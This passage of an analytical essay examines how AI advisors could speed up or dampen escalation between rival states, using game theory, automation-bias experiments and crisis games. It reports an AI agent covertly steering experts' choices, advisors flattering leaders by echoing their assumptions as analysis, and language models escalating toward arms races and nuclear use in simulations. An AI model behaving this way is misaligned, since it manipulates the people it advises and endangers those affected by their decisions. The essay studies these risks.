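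An advisor's recommendation also has no effect until a leader acts on it, whereas nobody approved each trade during the worst seconds of the crash. The need for a leader's decision sets a minimum time for each turn, although it may be short. In the PRISM scenario, American leaders deliberate for about 15 minutes, and Chinese leaders approve a strike within 5 minutes of the American order. People do not always have a calming effect, though. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that investors who sold during the crash made it worse.

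The biggest difference is that the E-mini recovered nearly all its losses in about 20 minutes, while nobody can reverse a missile strike. Moves before the first shot are easier to undo, since A's destroyer can sail home and B's launchers can return to their garages. A flash crash is therefore a better comparison for an early spiral of deployments than for a war. However, leaders may not know which move will be the last one they can undo.

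A falling price eventually attracts buyers because they can profit if it recovers, and their buying helped end the crash. Even in the early spiral between A and B, no third party profits by stepping in to reduce the fear. A mediator might try, but would need both governments' trust and probably more time than the market's five-second trading pause.

Finally, traders in Chicago shared an exchange that could halt trading for all of them at once. A and B have no such authority above them, so if their crisis accelerates, they would have to stop it themselves.

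### Where seconds matter

Cyber conflict is the closest parallel to a flash crash because nothing physical has to travel and software can make every move. Defense One describes two countries whose cyber defenses automatically trace an intrusion and attack its source. Country A tries to steal information, Country B's defenses strike back at A's networks, and A's defenses answer that attack. As the volume of attacks grows, it passes preset limits that allow each system to attack more networks. A small theft could become a large cyber conflict before anyone in either government had discussed it. The article said in 2015 that such "hacking back" was technically feasible but not American policy.

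Short-range fighting can also be too fast for deliberation. Price and colleagues describe the Close-In Weapon System, a rapid-firing gun on many American warships that shoots down incoming missiles and aircraft. A person decides when to put it in automatic mode, and it then fires at anything it detects as a target. If A's destroyer had such a gun in automatic mode and one of B's drones flew too close, the gun might destroy the drone before anyone could ask why it was there.

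An advisor to national leaders would have little to do in either case until the shooting or hacking was over. The conflicts most like a flash crash are therefore mainly a problem of automated weapons and cyber defenses. Advisors become important afterward, when B's leader asks whether the loss of the drone was an accident.

Most other conflicts are slower. Mobilizing an army takes days or weeks, and even an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that better surveillance would not make mobile launchers easy to destroy. The attacker would have to track all of them at once, pass their positions to its strike forces and wait for the weapons to arrive, and the launchers might move in the meantime. In the standoff, this delay gives B's leader some time even if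 A's advisor finds every launcher.

A fast conflict can still start a slow one or make it more dangerous. Suppose an exchange of automated cyberattacks disables B's coastal radar. B's leader may then have several hours to decide what to do about A's destroyers, but won't know where they are. Horowitz warns that a state afraid of losing a conventional war very quickly may prepare to launch nuclear weapons on warning, or authorize local commanders to use them. Either policy would speed up a decision that missile flight times and mobilization would otherwise slow down.

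### Will fear of accidents make states careful?

The best reason to doubt that states will build systems capable of starting a flash war, also given by Horowitz, is that militaries want their weapons to work and leaders want to keep control of escalation. This makes militaries less likely to rush unreliable AI into their most dangerous operations, as many warnings assume they will. The American military has already been slow to adopt AI systems, in large part because they are hard to test. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States also promised to keep a person involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

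Horowitz thinks a state's caution will depend heavily on whether it expects its nuclear forces to survive an attack. A state that expects them to survive has little reason to accept an unreliable system for the sake of speed. A more vulnerable state may be more tempted to accept one, and he suggests North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as examples. He adds that AI could also slow decisions down, because detecting a missile launch sooner would give a leader more time to check whether the warning was false.

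This argument is convincing for automated nuclear launch, where the danger is obvious and the extra speed is rarely worth it, but it is weaker for advisors. Asking an AI system for three options doesn't feel like risking an accident to a staff officer, and the officer's own government can't observe the whole loop. Testing one side's advisor alone may not reveal the danger either.

Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and to judge it accurately only with experience. He thinks the first period is the most dangerous, but stresses that there is not yet enough evidence to know how AI will affect nuclear stability. States may learn caution from accidents, but learning it from a serious crisis between nuclear powers would be very dangerous.

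### Circuit breakers, hotlines and pauses

The safeguard that stopped the E-mini was useful because it followed a number everyone could see, acted automatically, and applied to every trader in that contract. But it covered only part of the market. The financial-education institute IFM (2011) explains that the pause in futures trading interrupted the usual link between futures and shares. Many individual shares and funds kept falling while the E-mini recovered. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. Regulators later introduced circuit breakers for individual stocks.

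The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes something similar for war. States would agree on a measure of escalation, perhaps combining the number of fighters and fronts with the variety of weapons. A treaty would require every military AI system to contain a mechanism that paused or reduced offensive operations when the measure rose too fast. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening.

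Agreeing on the measure would be difficult. The E-mini had a single price, but A might count the dispersal of B's launchers as escalation while B counted it as protection. Checking compliance would be even harder. A could confirm by satellite that B's launchers had stopped moving, but not that B's cyber units had halted operations. According to the proposal, an aggressor might also make gains without triggering the pause, but some short-term defeats are acceptable to avoid a larger war.

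A hotline is much easier to arrange. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline lets A's leader explain that the second destroyer is there to protect the first, which no satellite photograph can show. But it works only if leaders use it in time and believe what they hear, and it doesn't stop any ships or missiles while they talk.

Other agreements can help states prepare for a crisis. Horowitz suggests an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement," modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, through which states would share information about autonomous systems they deploy. He also cites Presidents Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Both measures could make a rival's behavior easier to interpret, though neither would pause a crisis.

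Even without an agreement, one side can pause on its own. This worked on Amazon, where one seller cut its price and the other seller's pricing program followed, but military rivals have more to lose. Defense One compares the problem to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if both stopped. The country that ends its cyberattacks first remains exposed to the other's attacks.

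The standoff may be more hopeful if both leaders really want to avoid war. Suppose these numbers show how A's leader values the four possible results:

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0 | −5 |
| A continues | −1 | −2 |

A prefers to pause if B does, but pausing alone is A's worst result. If *p* is the chance that B will pause, pausing is worth −5(1 − p) to A and continuing is worth −p − 2(1 − p). Pausing is better only when p is above 75 percent, so a leader who thought B had a 60 percent chance of pausing would continue. B's leader might reason the same way, and the crisis would go on although both wanted to stop it.

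A hotline could help by raising each leader's confidence that the other will pause. Making forces less vulnerable could also help. If A's ships were safer, so that pausing alone meant a loss of 3 instead of 5, pausing would make sense for A with only a 50 percent chance that B would pause too.

Neither change would be enough if A valued exploiting B's pause at +1, above the 0 it gets when both pause. A would then do better by continuing at every value of p, as in the prisoner's dilemma. B would need a way to detect that A was still moving and respond before A's advantage became decisive. Fast advice could help B do that, but it could also help A exploit the pause.

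## Do human leaders interrupt the feedback?

An AI advisor's recommendations affect the standoff only through a leader's orders, so A's and B's leaders can each weaken or strengthen the feedback loop between the two sides.

### What a leader can do with advice

Suppose A's advisor sees the empty launcher garages and recommends sending a third destroyer. A's leader has three broad choices:

- *Filter the advice*: question it, check it against other sources and act on only part of it, perhaps by sending the destroyer but keeping it well away from the shoal.
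- *Pass it through*: approve it with little scrutiny.
- *Amplify it*: look for support for an existing view and go further than the advisor recommended. A leader who already expects an attack might ask for evidence of one and then send two destroyers.

The arms-race model shows how much this choice can matter. In its calm pair, each side keeps two units near the shoal regardless of what the other does, and adds 0.8 units for every unit on the other side. If both advisors now recommend that 0.8 response, leaders who filter the advice respond with three-quarters of it, or 0.6 units, and leaders who amplify it respond with one and a half times as much, or 1.2 units.

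The choice also affects speed. Even if an advisor prepares options instantly, B needs 3 hours to detect a move and 9 to carry out its reply, plus the time its leader takes to decide. The assumed decision times in the table are 8 hours for a leader who filters, a few minutes for one who passes advice through, and 1 hour for one who amplifies. A's turns take as long as B's.

| What both leaders do | Each side's reaction | Loop gain | Hours per turn | Eventual level on each side |
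|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 0.6 | 0.36 | 20 | 5 |
| Pass through | 0.8 | 0.64 | 12 | 10 |
| Amplify | 1.2 | 1.44 | 13 | keeps growing |

The advice is the same in every row. After a week, the leaders who amplify it have about 79 units each. If they took 8 hours over each decision but still went 50% further than advised, they would have about 33, so deliberation alone would slow this spiral but not end it.

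One careful leader may be enough to stop the crisis from escalating indefinitely. If A's leader filters its AI's advice and B's leader amplifies its own AI's advice, the loop gain is 0.72, so the standoff settles at about 11 units for A and 16 for B.

Filtering calms this crisis because the leaders discount a recommendation to add forces, but leaders can also discount reassurance. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. If A's advisor advises that B is probably just defending itself and A's leader refuses to believe it, the human is the one making the crisis worse.

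### How readily do people follow AI advice?

Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies, makes a leader more likely to act on bad advice. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's advice despite good evidence that the system is reliable.

The largest experiment on this in a military setting is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could keep or change their answer.

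People with the least background in AI changed their answers 20 percent of the time after receiving AI advice. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people whose background was close to the sample average and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. These rates include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, so people probably switched more often when it disagreed. People also switched more in harder rounds, and less if they had done well in practice. On this evidence, a leader who has used AI a little and faces an unfamiliar problem may be especially likely to defer to it.

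Soldiers may be less likely than civilians to follow wrong AI advice. In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and civilians 9.0 percent. The AI was wrong in only about half of those rounds. When it was wrong, cadets had an estimated chance of about 8 percent of following it and civilians about 18 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

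The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the source of the advice had been extensively tested as when it was still being tested, while the civilians barely distinguished between the two. Military training is a plausible reason, but the civilians took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap in time between the two groups doesn't matter much, but it makes the effect of training harder to isolate.

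They also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, and conclude that aversion is more common than automation bias. This result is much weaker. The number of rounds they analyzed is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the 45 percent seems to include people who were right the first time and sensibly kept their answer.

Both experiments also used a task with a right answer, which people could check in the easier rounds. A's leader has no such way to check B's intentions. The randomized trial in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, is a closer parallel, though not a military one. Fifty specialists in causal inference, the study of what causes what, analyzed data with an AI agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. At four points in the analysis, they had to choose between two defensible options. Without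 their knowledge, a coin flip had determined which option the agent would favor.

They chose the agent's preferred option 86 percent of the time. Afterward, more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent when justifying their choices. The agent's effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could have been due to chance.

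The trial was small and nobody's safety depended on it, but the result is still worrying for crisis advice because leaders can't correct for an influence they don't notice. Suppose A's and B's leaders would each react at 0.7 on their own, and both advisors recommend 1.3. If each leader gives the advisor half the weight, both react at 1.0, and the loop gain is exactly 1, the dividing line. The agent's preference moved the specialists' choices at those four points by 72 percentage points. If each leader gave the advisor a weight of 72 percent, both would react at about 1.13, and the crisis would spiral.

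Better advisors won't necessarily solve this. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Leaders may therefore be less likely to catch a mistake by an advisor that has been right for years. They may also lose some of their ability to judge the advice. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues that commanders develop their intuition through practice, and that deferring to AI erodes it.

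### Hearing one's own view back

A leader can also get bad advice by asking an AI advisor leading questions. The AI may then amplify the leader's biases by repeating their assumptions as if they were objective analysis, a risk Yarhi-Milo warned of in November 2026. The leader may even treat the answer as a second opinion.

Suppose A's leader has seen the photographs of the garages and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B is preparing to attack. The leader asks the advisor to set out the evidence for an attack, and the advisor writes four well-organized pages based on the same photographs. If the leader treats the brief as independent evidence that is three times as likely to appear when B is preparing to attack as when it isn't, the estimate rises to 82 percent. It should have stayed at 60 because the brief contains nothing new.

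In the earlier example, where A's reaction rose with its estimate of an attack, an estimate of 60 percent gave a reaction of 1.1, and 82 percent gives about 1.32. If B reacts at 0.8, the loop gain rises from 0.88 to 1.05. A standoff that would have leveled off now keeps escalating, although A has learned nothing about B.

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, also warn that AI could amplify people's blind spots and overwhelm leaders with information. An overloaded leader has less time to notice that a brief repeats what the staff already believed. The risk may be greatest when someone consults a chatbot alone, with no colleague to object to the question. The American general commanding US forces in South Korea has told reporters that he already uses ChatGPT regularly to help with command decisions, according to Keating's (2026)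 Vox article, *How AI could make wars go nuclear*.

On the opposing view, an AI advisor could challenge a leader when human staff are reluctant to. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop at the Carnegie Endowment in which experts on technology and the region discussed a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The organizers offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military options and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it recommended what it did, and to compare its advice with that of the people in the room. They needed reasons to trust the assistant, as they would with any other advisor, and checking its advice would have slowed the decision.

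Chivvis and Kavanagh suggest that such an assistant could reduce groupthink by attacking the preferred plan or raising options nobody had considered. It might also stop leaders from fixating on the first option they heard. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defense institute RUSI, proposes using AI to study where escalation tends to get out of control and where leaders can contain it. In the standoff, A's leader could ask for the three most likely innocent explanations of the empty garages and for evidence that would distinguish them from preparations to fire.

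But Chivvis and Kavanagh also think AI could make groupthink worse. One of their experts compared having an AI system in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, because junior analysts might hesitate to contradict it. The agencies with the most money will also probably build the best systems, and a Defense Department advisor could give military options more weight than a State Department one would.

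These arguments are compatible, because the same system can flatter a leader who asks for support and challenge one who asks for objections. It is harder to predict which request leaders will make under pressure. The Carnegie experts were skeptical of an imaginary assistant in a discussion about AI, when people are most likely to be on guard. The causal-inference specialists had a real assistant and a task to finish, and they mostly went along with the assistant. Relying on leaders to ask for objections is therefore risky. It would be safer for staff to always request the case against each option before the leader sees any recommendation.

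### What people have done in crisis games

Crisis games can put people under some of this pressure, but the best-known ones involving AI have mostly tested something other than advice.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research organization RAND, used a game to study AI and autonomous forces. Players set their systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve, and the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. The game is evidence of what can happen when forces act faster than leaders can check what they do.

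Jacquelyn Schneider's games at Stanford's Hoover Institution also focus on automated force. Keating played in one in late 2025, alongside congressional staffers and China specialists from both American parties. His group played senior Chinese military leaders advising President Xi in a confrontation over Taiwan. The group had to decide whether to turn on an AI system that could coordinate the defenses of all Chinese ships in the area and fire at threats. The system had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat.

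Every group of players turned the system on but required a human order before it could fire, and they kept that rule however dangerous the crisis became. A few days later in the scenario, the system malfunctioned, fired on an American ship anyway and killed some of those aboard. The malfunction was scripted, so it isn't evidence of how often such failures would happen. The players' choices suggest that people are reluctant to hand over the decision to fire, but they don't show how critically the same people would read a brief recommending that they fire.

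An accident like this could also make the other side react more strongly. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which participants were more willing to retaliate when a rival's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved. People may assume that a machine's aggressive behavior is what its designers intended, even if the machine has malfunctioned.

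The 2023 games at CSIS varied only what players knew about the rival's AI. Players received no AI advice as part of the experiment, and the games did not test autonomous forces. In their discussions, players still showed some of the habits that would help a leader filter AI advice well. They looked for direct contact with the rival's human leaders, and some were willing to slow operations to make time for diplomacy.

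Uncertainty about the rival's AI capabilities changed how players sent signals. In the opening round, players who knew those capabilities chose the mildest type of response 10 times, while players who didn't chose it 4 times. Mid-range moves that would test the rival made up 60 percent of the uncertain players' choices, against 36 percent in the other group. The average severity was about the same in both groups. The uncertain players later justified their stronger response to the rival's widespread strikes as "escalating to de-escalate," or hitting harder in the hope of ending the conflict.

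A better test of AI advisors would put people in charge of both A and B and let each side's moves shape the other's next decision. Organizers would give some pairs of leaders AI advisors and others only human staff, then compare how strongly and quickly the leaders reacted. They could also vary whether the advisor's first brief supported the leader's view or challenged it. Games played only by AI models can't show whether human leaders interrupt the feedback, because no human leaders are there to filter the advice.

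### What promises of human control leave out

There are two main promises that people will control the use of nuclear weapons. The United States made the first in 2022, and Britain and France joined it in a similar statement that year. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to the second in 2024.

These promises are useful because they rule out a system that launches missiles on its own, but such a system may not be the most likely danger. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand over launch decisions, but that AI is already making people more likely to start a nuclear war, partly by increasing the risk of miscalculation.

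Suppose A's early-warning system detects a launch from B's coast, and an AI advisor estimates an 85 percent chance that it is a nuclear attack. A's leader has ten minutes, no other assessment and no time to ask for one. If the leader orders a nuclear strike, a human has made the decision and A has kept its promise, but the AI's estimate may have determined what the leader decided. Agahi points out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) that AI may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context to judge whether it is a real threat. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast in July 2026 asked what a human in the loop means if all their information comes from AI.

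The 2022 American and allied commitments go somewhat further than the Biden–Xi agreement by requiring human involvement in actions critical to informing a decision about nuclear use, as well as in carrying it out. This could cover an advisor's assessment, but an analyst who glances at the 85 percent estimate and forwards it is also involved. The commitments don't specify how much of the assessment a person must check, or whether the leader must have a source that doesn't depend on AI. More detailed rules may not exist even within governments. In *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, a 2025 Politico article, Michael Hirsh quotes Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, who knew of no standing Pentagon guidance on whether or how to integrate AI into nuclear command and control.

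The promises also apply only to nuclear use. They do not cover A's decision to send a second destroyer or B's decision to disperse its launchers, although such moves could leave a leader with ten minutes to decide.

A and B could each promise that their leaders would see at least one assessment prepared without AI before any major military move. Either side could benefit from adopting this rule alone. But B couldn't confirm that A's leader had read the assessment, or that the official who wrote it hadn't consulted a chatbot.

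## What happens when both advisors recommend the same move?

Leaders who question their advice can still get into trouble if both sides' advisors recommend the same thing. Mirrored recommendations, where opposing sides independently receive the same kind of advice, can make a crisis safer or more dangerous. The effect depends on what the recommendations have in common and on whether the two sides do better by making the same choice or different ones.

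### The same action, rule or mistake

Two advisors can recommend the same action for different reasons. A's advisor recommends keeping both destroyers at the shoal, B's recommends sending both frigates there to stay, and both briefs could be titled "Hold your ground." But if A's advisor gives most weight to A's reputation with its allies and B's gives most weight to fishing rights, an offer about fishing could change B's advice but not A's.

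Two advisors can also apply the same rule and recommend opposite actions, because their states face different situations. Suppose both follow the rule "move forces if a surprise attack would destroy more than half of them." B expects to lose five of its six launchers if A attacks while they are in their garages, so B's advisor recommends dispersing them. A expects to lose at most one of its two destroyers, so A's advisor recommends leaving them where they are.

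Jervis describes a similar contrast after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with stable politics, so it could wait until an aggressor made its intentions clear. Austria had strong neighbors and would have been in grave danger by then. If both had followed a rule such as "act before the threat becomes unmanageable," Britain would have waited and Austria would have intervened early.

A state's position includes its goals. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes simulated crises in which AI models playing two states repeatedly avoided escalation, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. But the simulation turned nuclear when the organizers told that same side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

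Two advisors can also misread an event in the same way. Suppose a merchant ship hits an old mine near the shoal, and both advisors identify the explosion as a missile strike. Each state knows it didn't fire a missile, so it blames the other.

### A game of Chicken at the shoal

If both advisors recommend holding firm, the standoff may resemble Chicken, a game named after a contest in which two drivers head toward each other. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) ranks the outcomes for each driver from best to worst: driving straight while the other swerves, both swerving, being the only one to swerve, and crashing.

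A side that holds keeps its ships at the shoal, and a side that yields sails away. If both hold, their ships collide or fire on each other. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B yields | B holds |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| A holds | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A should hold if it is sure that B will yield, and yield if it is sure that B will hold. Two outcomes are therefore stable, one where A holds and B yields and one where B holds and A yields. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. But both sides face the same payoffs, so the payoffs don't determine which side should yield.

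There is a third equilibrium, in which each side is unpredictable. If *q* is the chance that B holds, A's two choices are worth:

Holding: 1·(1 − q) − 10·q = 1 − 11q

Yielding: 0·(1 − q) − 1·q = −q

A's expected payoffs from holding and yielding are equal when the probability that B holds, q, is 0.1. If B holds less often, A should always hold, and if B holds more often, A should always yield. The same reasoning applies to B. When each side holds with probability 0.1, neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, and if their choices are independent, they collide in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of crises.

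Neither advisor has to randomize to produce these probabilities. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, treats such probabilities as one player's uncertainty about what another will do. A's advisor could follow a fixed procedure that recommends holding in one crisis out of ten, as long as B can't tell which one.

### What correlation does to the collision rate

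The 1 percent figure assumes that the two advisors' recommendations are unrelated. If the advisors are similar, they may favor holding in the same crises. Let *r* be the correlation between their recommendations, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 means that they always match. If each recommends holding with probability *p*, and both leaders follow the advice, then:

P(both hold) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

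The first term is the collision rate for independent advisors, and the second is what correlation adds. With p = 0.1, the results are:

| Correlation r | Both hold | Only one holds | Both yield | Average payoff per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 81% | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 85.5% | −0.55 |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 90% | −1 |

Each advisor is just as cautious in the bottom row as in the top one, but collisions are ten times as common. Mutual yielding also becomes more common, so using similar advisors could look successful for some time. At r = 0.5, there is a 57 percent chance that ten crises in a row would pass without a collision.

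A leader who knew about the correlation would not follow the advice to hold. At r = 0.5, if A's advisor recommends holding, there is a 55 percent chance that B's does too. Holding is then worth −5.05 to A, and yielding −0.55. But A's developers may know only that their advisor recommends holding in 10 percent of crises, which is the right rate against an independent rival.

*Coordination Mechanisms with Partially Specified Probabilities* (2026) works through two examples. In the first, two divisions of a company want to use the same technical standard, and each knows how often it will receive each recommendation but not how the two divisions' recommendations are related. Following the recommendations looks sensible, but the two always differ, so the divisions never choose the same standard. In the second, two firms play Chicken and know only that they will never both be advised to expand.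 Both are always advised to stay small, and they earn 5 each, more than the 14/3 each could expect from the best scheme with fully known probabilities. Hiding how the recommendations are related can therefore help if both sides receive the cautious one.

A and B could try to use this by making both advisors more cautious. If the advisors always made the same recommendation, they would have to recommend holding in only 1 percent of crises to bring the collision rate back to 1 percent. But B would then be tempted to replace its advisor with one that always recommends holding, because against a rival that yields 99 percent of the time, holding is worth 0.89 and yielding is worth −0.01. A would be tempted to do the same, and if both did, they would collide every time.

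### A signal that assigns roles

A and B can avoid collisions in Chicken by using a shared signal to decide who holds and who yields. Suppose they watch the same coin toss and agree that A holds and B yields on heads, and the reverse on tails. On heads, A expects B to yield, so it gains nothing by yielding too. On tails, A expects B to hold, so it would lose 10 by holding but only 1 by yielding. The same reasoning applies to B, so both follow the coin. They never collide, and each averages 0 instead of −0.1.

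In a correlated equilibrium, which Aumann introduced in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (1974), each side's recommendation comes from a shared chance event, and neither side can gain by ignoring its own recommendation as long as the other follows. Advisors that are only similar don't meet this condition in the game of Chicken, because a leader who knew how often their advice matched would reject a recommendation to hold firm.

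The signal can also be private. In a Chicken example from Aumann's 1987 paper, both players get 6 if both yield and 0 if they collide. If only one holds, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2. A device picks one of the three outcomes without a collision at random and tells each player only its own move. A player told to hold knows that the other will yield, so holding earns 7 rather than 6. A player told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to hold or yield, so yielding earns 4 on average and holding 3.5. Both therefore follow the device and average 5, while a public coin toss to decide who yields would give them an average of 4.5.

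At the shoal, the two sides could follow a private signal under which only A holds in one of every eleven crises, only B holds in another, and both yield in the other nine. They would then behave almost exactly as they would with independent advisors, except that they would avoid the collisions that otherwise occur in 1 percent of crises.

Airliners use a data link to avoid making the same move. According to an FAA presentation, when two aircraft carry the TCAS II collision-avoidance system, their units coordinate over this link so that one crew can receive an instruction to climb while the other receives one to descend. Without the link, two identical units might both recommend climbing.

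A shared rule can replace the link if the two sides are in different positions. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) gives the example of cars at an intersection, where a driver yields to a car on the right. A similar rule applies to ships crossing paths at sea. If A's destroyer and B's frigate both follow it, one will turn while the other keeps its course.

No such rule settles who should leave the shoal. A and B might agree that whoever was there first may stay, and if they also agreed on the history, their advisors would recommend different moves. But each advisor may rely on its own government's records, in which that side arrived first. Both would then apply the same rule and recommend holding.

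People don't always follow even a well-designed signal. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024), a review named after Aumann's 1974 paper, cites a Chicken experiment in which players followed about 75 percent of recommendations that formed a correlated equilibrium and 53 percent of those that didn't. In another experiment, players followed advice to yield 75 percent of the time and advice to hold 65 percent. If A and B followed the coin at those rates, they would both hold in 0.65 × 0.25, or about 16 percent, of crises. Leaders might be more careful than players who risked only a smaller payment, but leaders might also find it harder to give up a shoal because of a coin toss.

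AI models show a similar gap between matching and taking different roles. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people and 16 language models to name things such as a city or a color. When the goal was to match a partner, copies of the same model gave the same answer 72 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for people. When the goal was to differ, copies still matched 27 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for pairs of different models and 4 percent for people. The models often reasoned correctly that they should pick something obscure, but similar reasoning could lead two copies to the same obscure answer.

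*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu et al., 2026) tested 13 models against copies of themselves in one-shot games without communication. Several of the smaller models did well in games that rewarded matching choices but almost as badly as possible in games that rewarded different choices. In Chicken, most of the smaller models scored near the equilibrium benchmark, but Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna scored far above it. More capable advisors may therefore avoid some of these failures. But a high score in Chicken doesn't necessarily mean that one copy yielded and the other didn't, since two copies that both yield also avoid the worst result.

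### When matching advice keeps the peace

In an assurance game, also known as a Stag Hunt, each side's best choice is to do the same as the other. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Each prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, but a hunter who expects another to leave does better to chase a rabbit. Jervis notes that merely voicing a suspicion that someone will leave can make the others more likely to leave.

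Schelling's example of surprise attack is an assurance game. Each side gets 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both attack at once. If only one attacks, it gets 0.5 and its victim gets −0.5. Deciding whether to pause a crisis is also an assurance game if both leaders really want to avoid war.

Suppose each advisor now recommends attacking in 10 percent of crises, because of false alarms, and the leaders follow the advice. With independent advisors, at least one side attacks in 19 percent of crises. With perfectly matched advisors, that share falls to 10 percent, and each side's average payoff rises from 0.81 to 0.90. Matching helps both sides here, although attacks by both at once rise from 1 percent of crises to 10 percent.

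Whatever the exact payoffs, the order of preferences guarantees that correlation hurts in Chicken and helps in an assurance game. If each advisor recommends each move as often as before, greater correlation replaces two mismatched crises, one in which A acts alone and one in which B does, with two matched ones, one in which neither acts and one in which both do. In Chicken, A gets +1 and −1 in the mismatched crises, for a total of 0, and 0 and −10 in the matched ones, for a total of −10. In Schelling's game, A gets 0.5 and −0.5 in the mismatched crises, also a total of 0, but 1 and 0 in the matched ones, for a total of 1.

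But matching advice also makes a bad recommendation harder to reject. If the advisors are independent, A's leader can receive a recommendation to attack and still expect B to wait 90 percent of the time, so A should wait. If they always match, B is receiving the same recommendation, and attacking becomes A's best reply. Two states that both prefer peace could then attack each other because each correctly expects the other to attack.

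Making forces less vulnerable reduces this danger. Jervis argues that a state that can survive being exploited can wait to see what its rival does. If the victim of a surprise attack lost only 0.1 instead of 0.5, while the attacker still gained 0.5, A should wait unless it thought B was more than 83 percent likely to attack, up from 50 percent.

### Which crises reward a match?

Matching advice is most dangerous when each side wants the other to back down and disaster follows if neither does. Disputes over who leaves a shoal, lifts a blockade or turns a convoy around can take this form. Matching advice is most useful when each side would show restraint if it expected the other to do the same, for example by keeping missiles unfueled or pausing deployments.

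The effect of a shared misreading depends on whether it takes one frightened government or two to start a war. Suppose each advisor has a 10 percent chance of mistaking the exploding merchant ship for the victim of a missile strike. If their errors are independent, both make the mistake 1 percent of the time, and at least one does 19 percent of the time. If their errors always coincide, both figures are 10 percent. Correlated errors therefore make war more likely when one calm government can stop the crisis, for example by refusing to answer a show of force, and less likely when one frightened government is enough to start it.

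Some conflicts fit neither Chicken nor Stag Hunt. Oye relays a warning by the political scientist Harrison Wagner that these games are often poor models of international situations, and suggests that analysts of a conflict should first ask whether the states had any shared interest. If A and B would each rather fight than accept any arrangement that leaves the other at the shoal, the conflict does not come from their advisors' similarity, so giving them different advisors will not prevent it.

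One crisis can also contain both games. A and B may be playing Chicken with their ships at the shoal and an assurance game with their missile forces, and the same two advisors may handle both. The advisors then need to recommend different roles for A and B at the shoal, but recommend that both wait before using their missiles.

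## What have AI models done when they played both sides of a crisis?

Researchers have run crisis games in which AI models play the governments on both sides. Each model responds to the other's decisions, and there are no human leaders in the games, so every choice a model makes takes effect.

### Eight nations run by one model

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and much-cited experiment in which AI models played eight fictional nations, each with its own history and goals, over 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and all eight learned of the others' choices at the same time.

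The experiment tested five models, but in each simulation one model ran all eight nations, with each copy representing a different country. Most of the models escalated even when the simulation began without a conflict. Arms races were common, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons. Because no simulation mixed models, the results can't show whether copies of one model escalate more than different models would.

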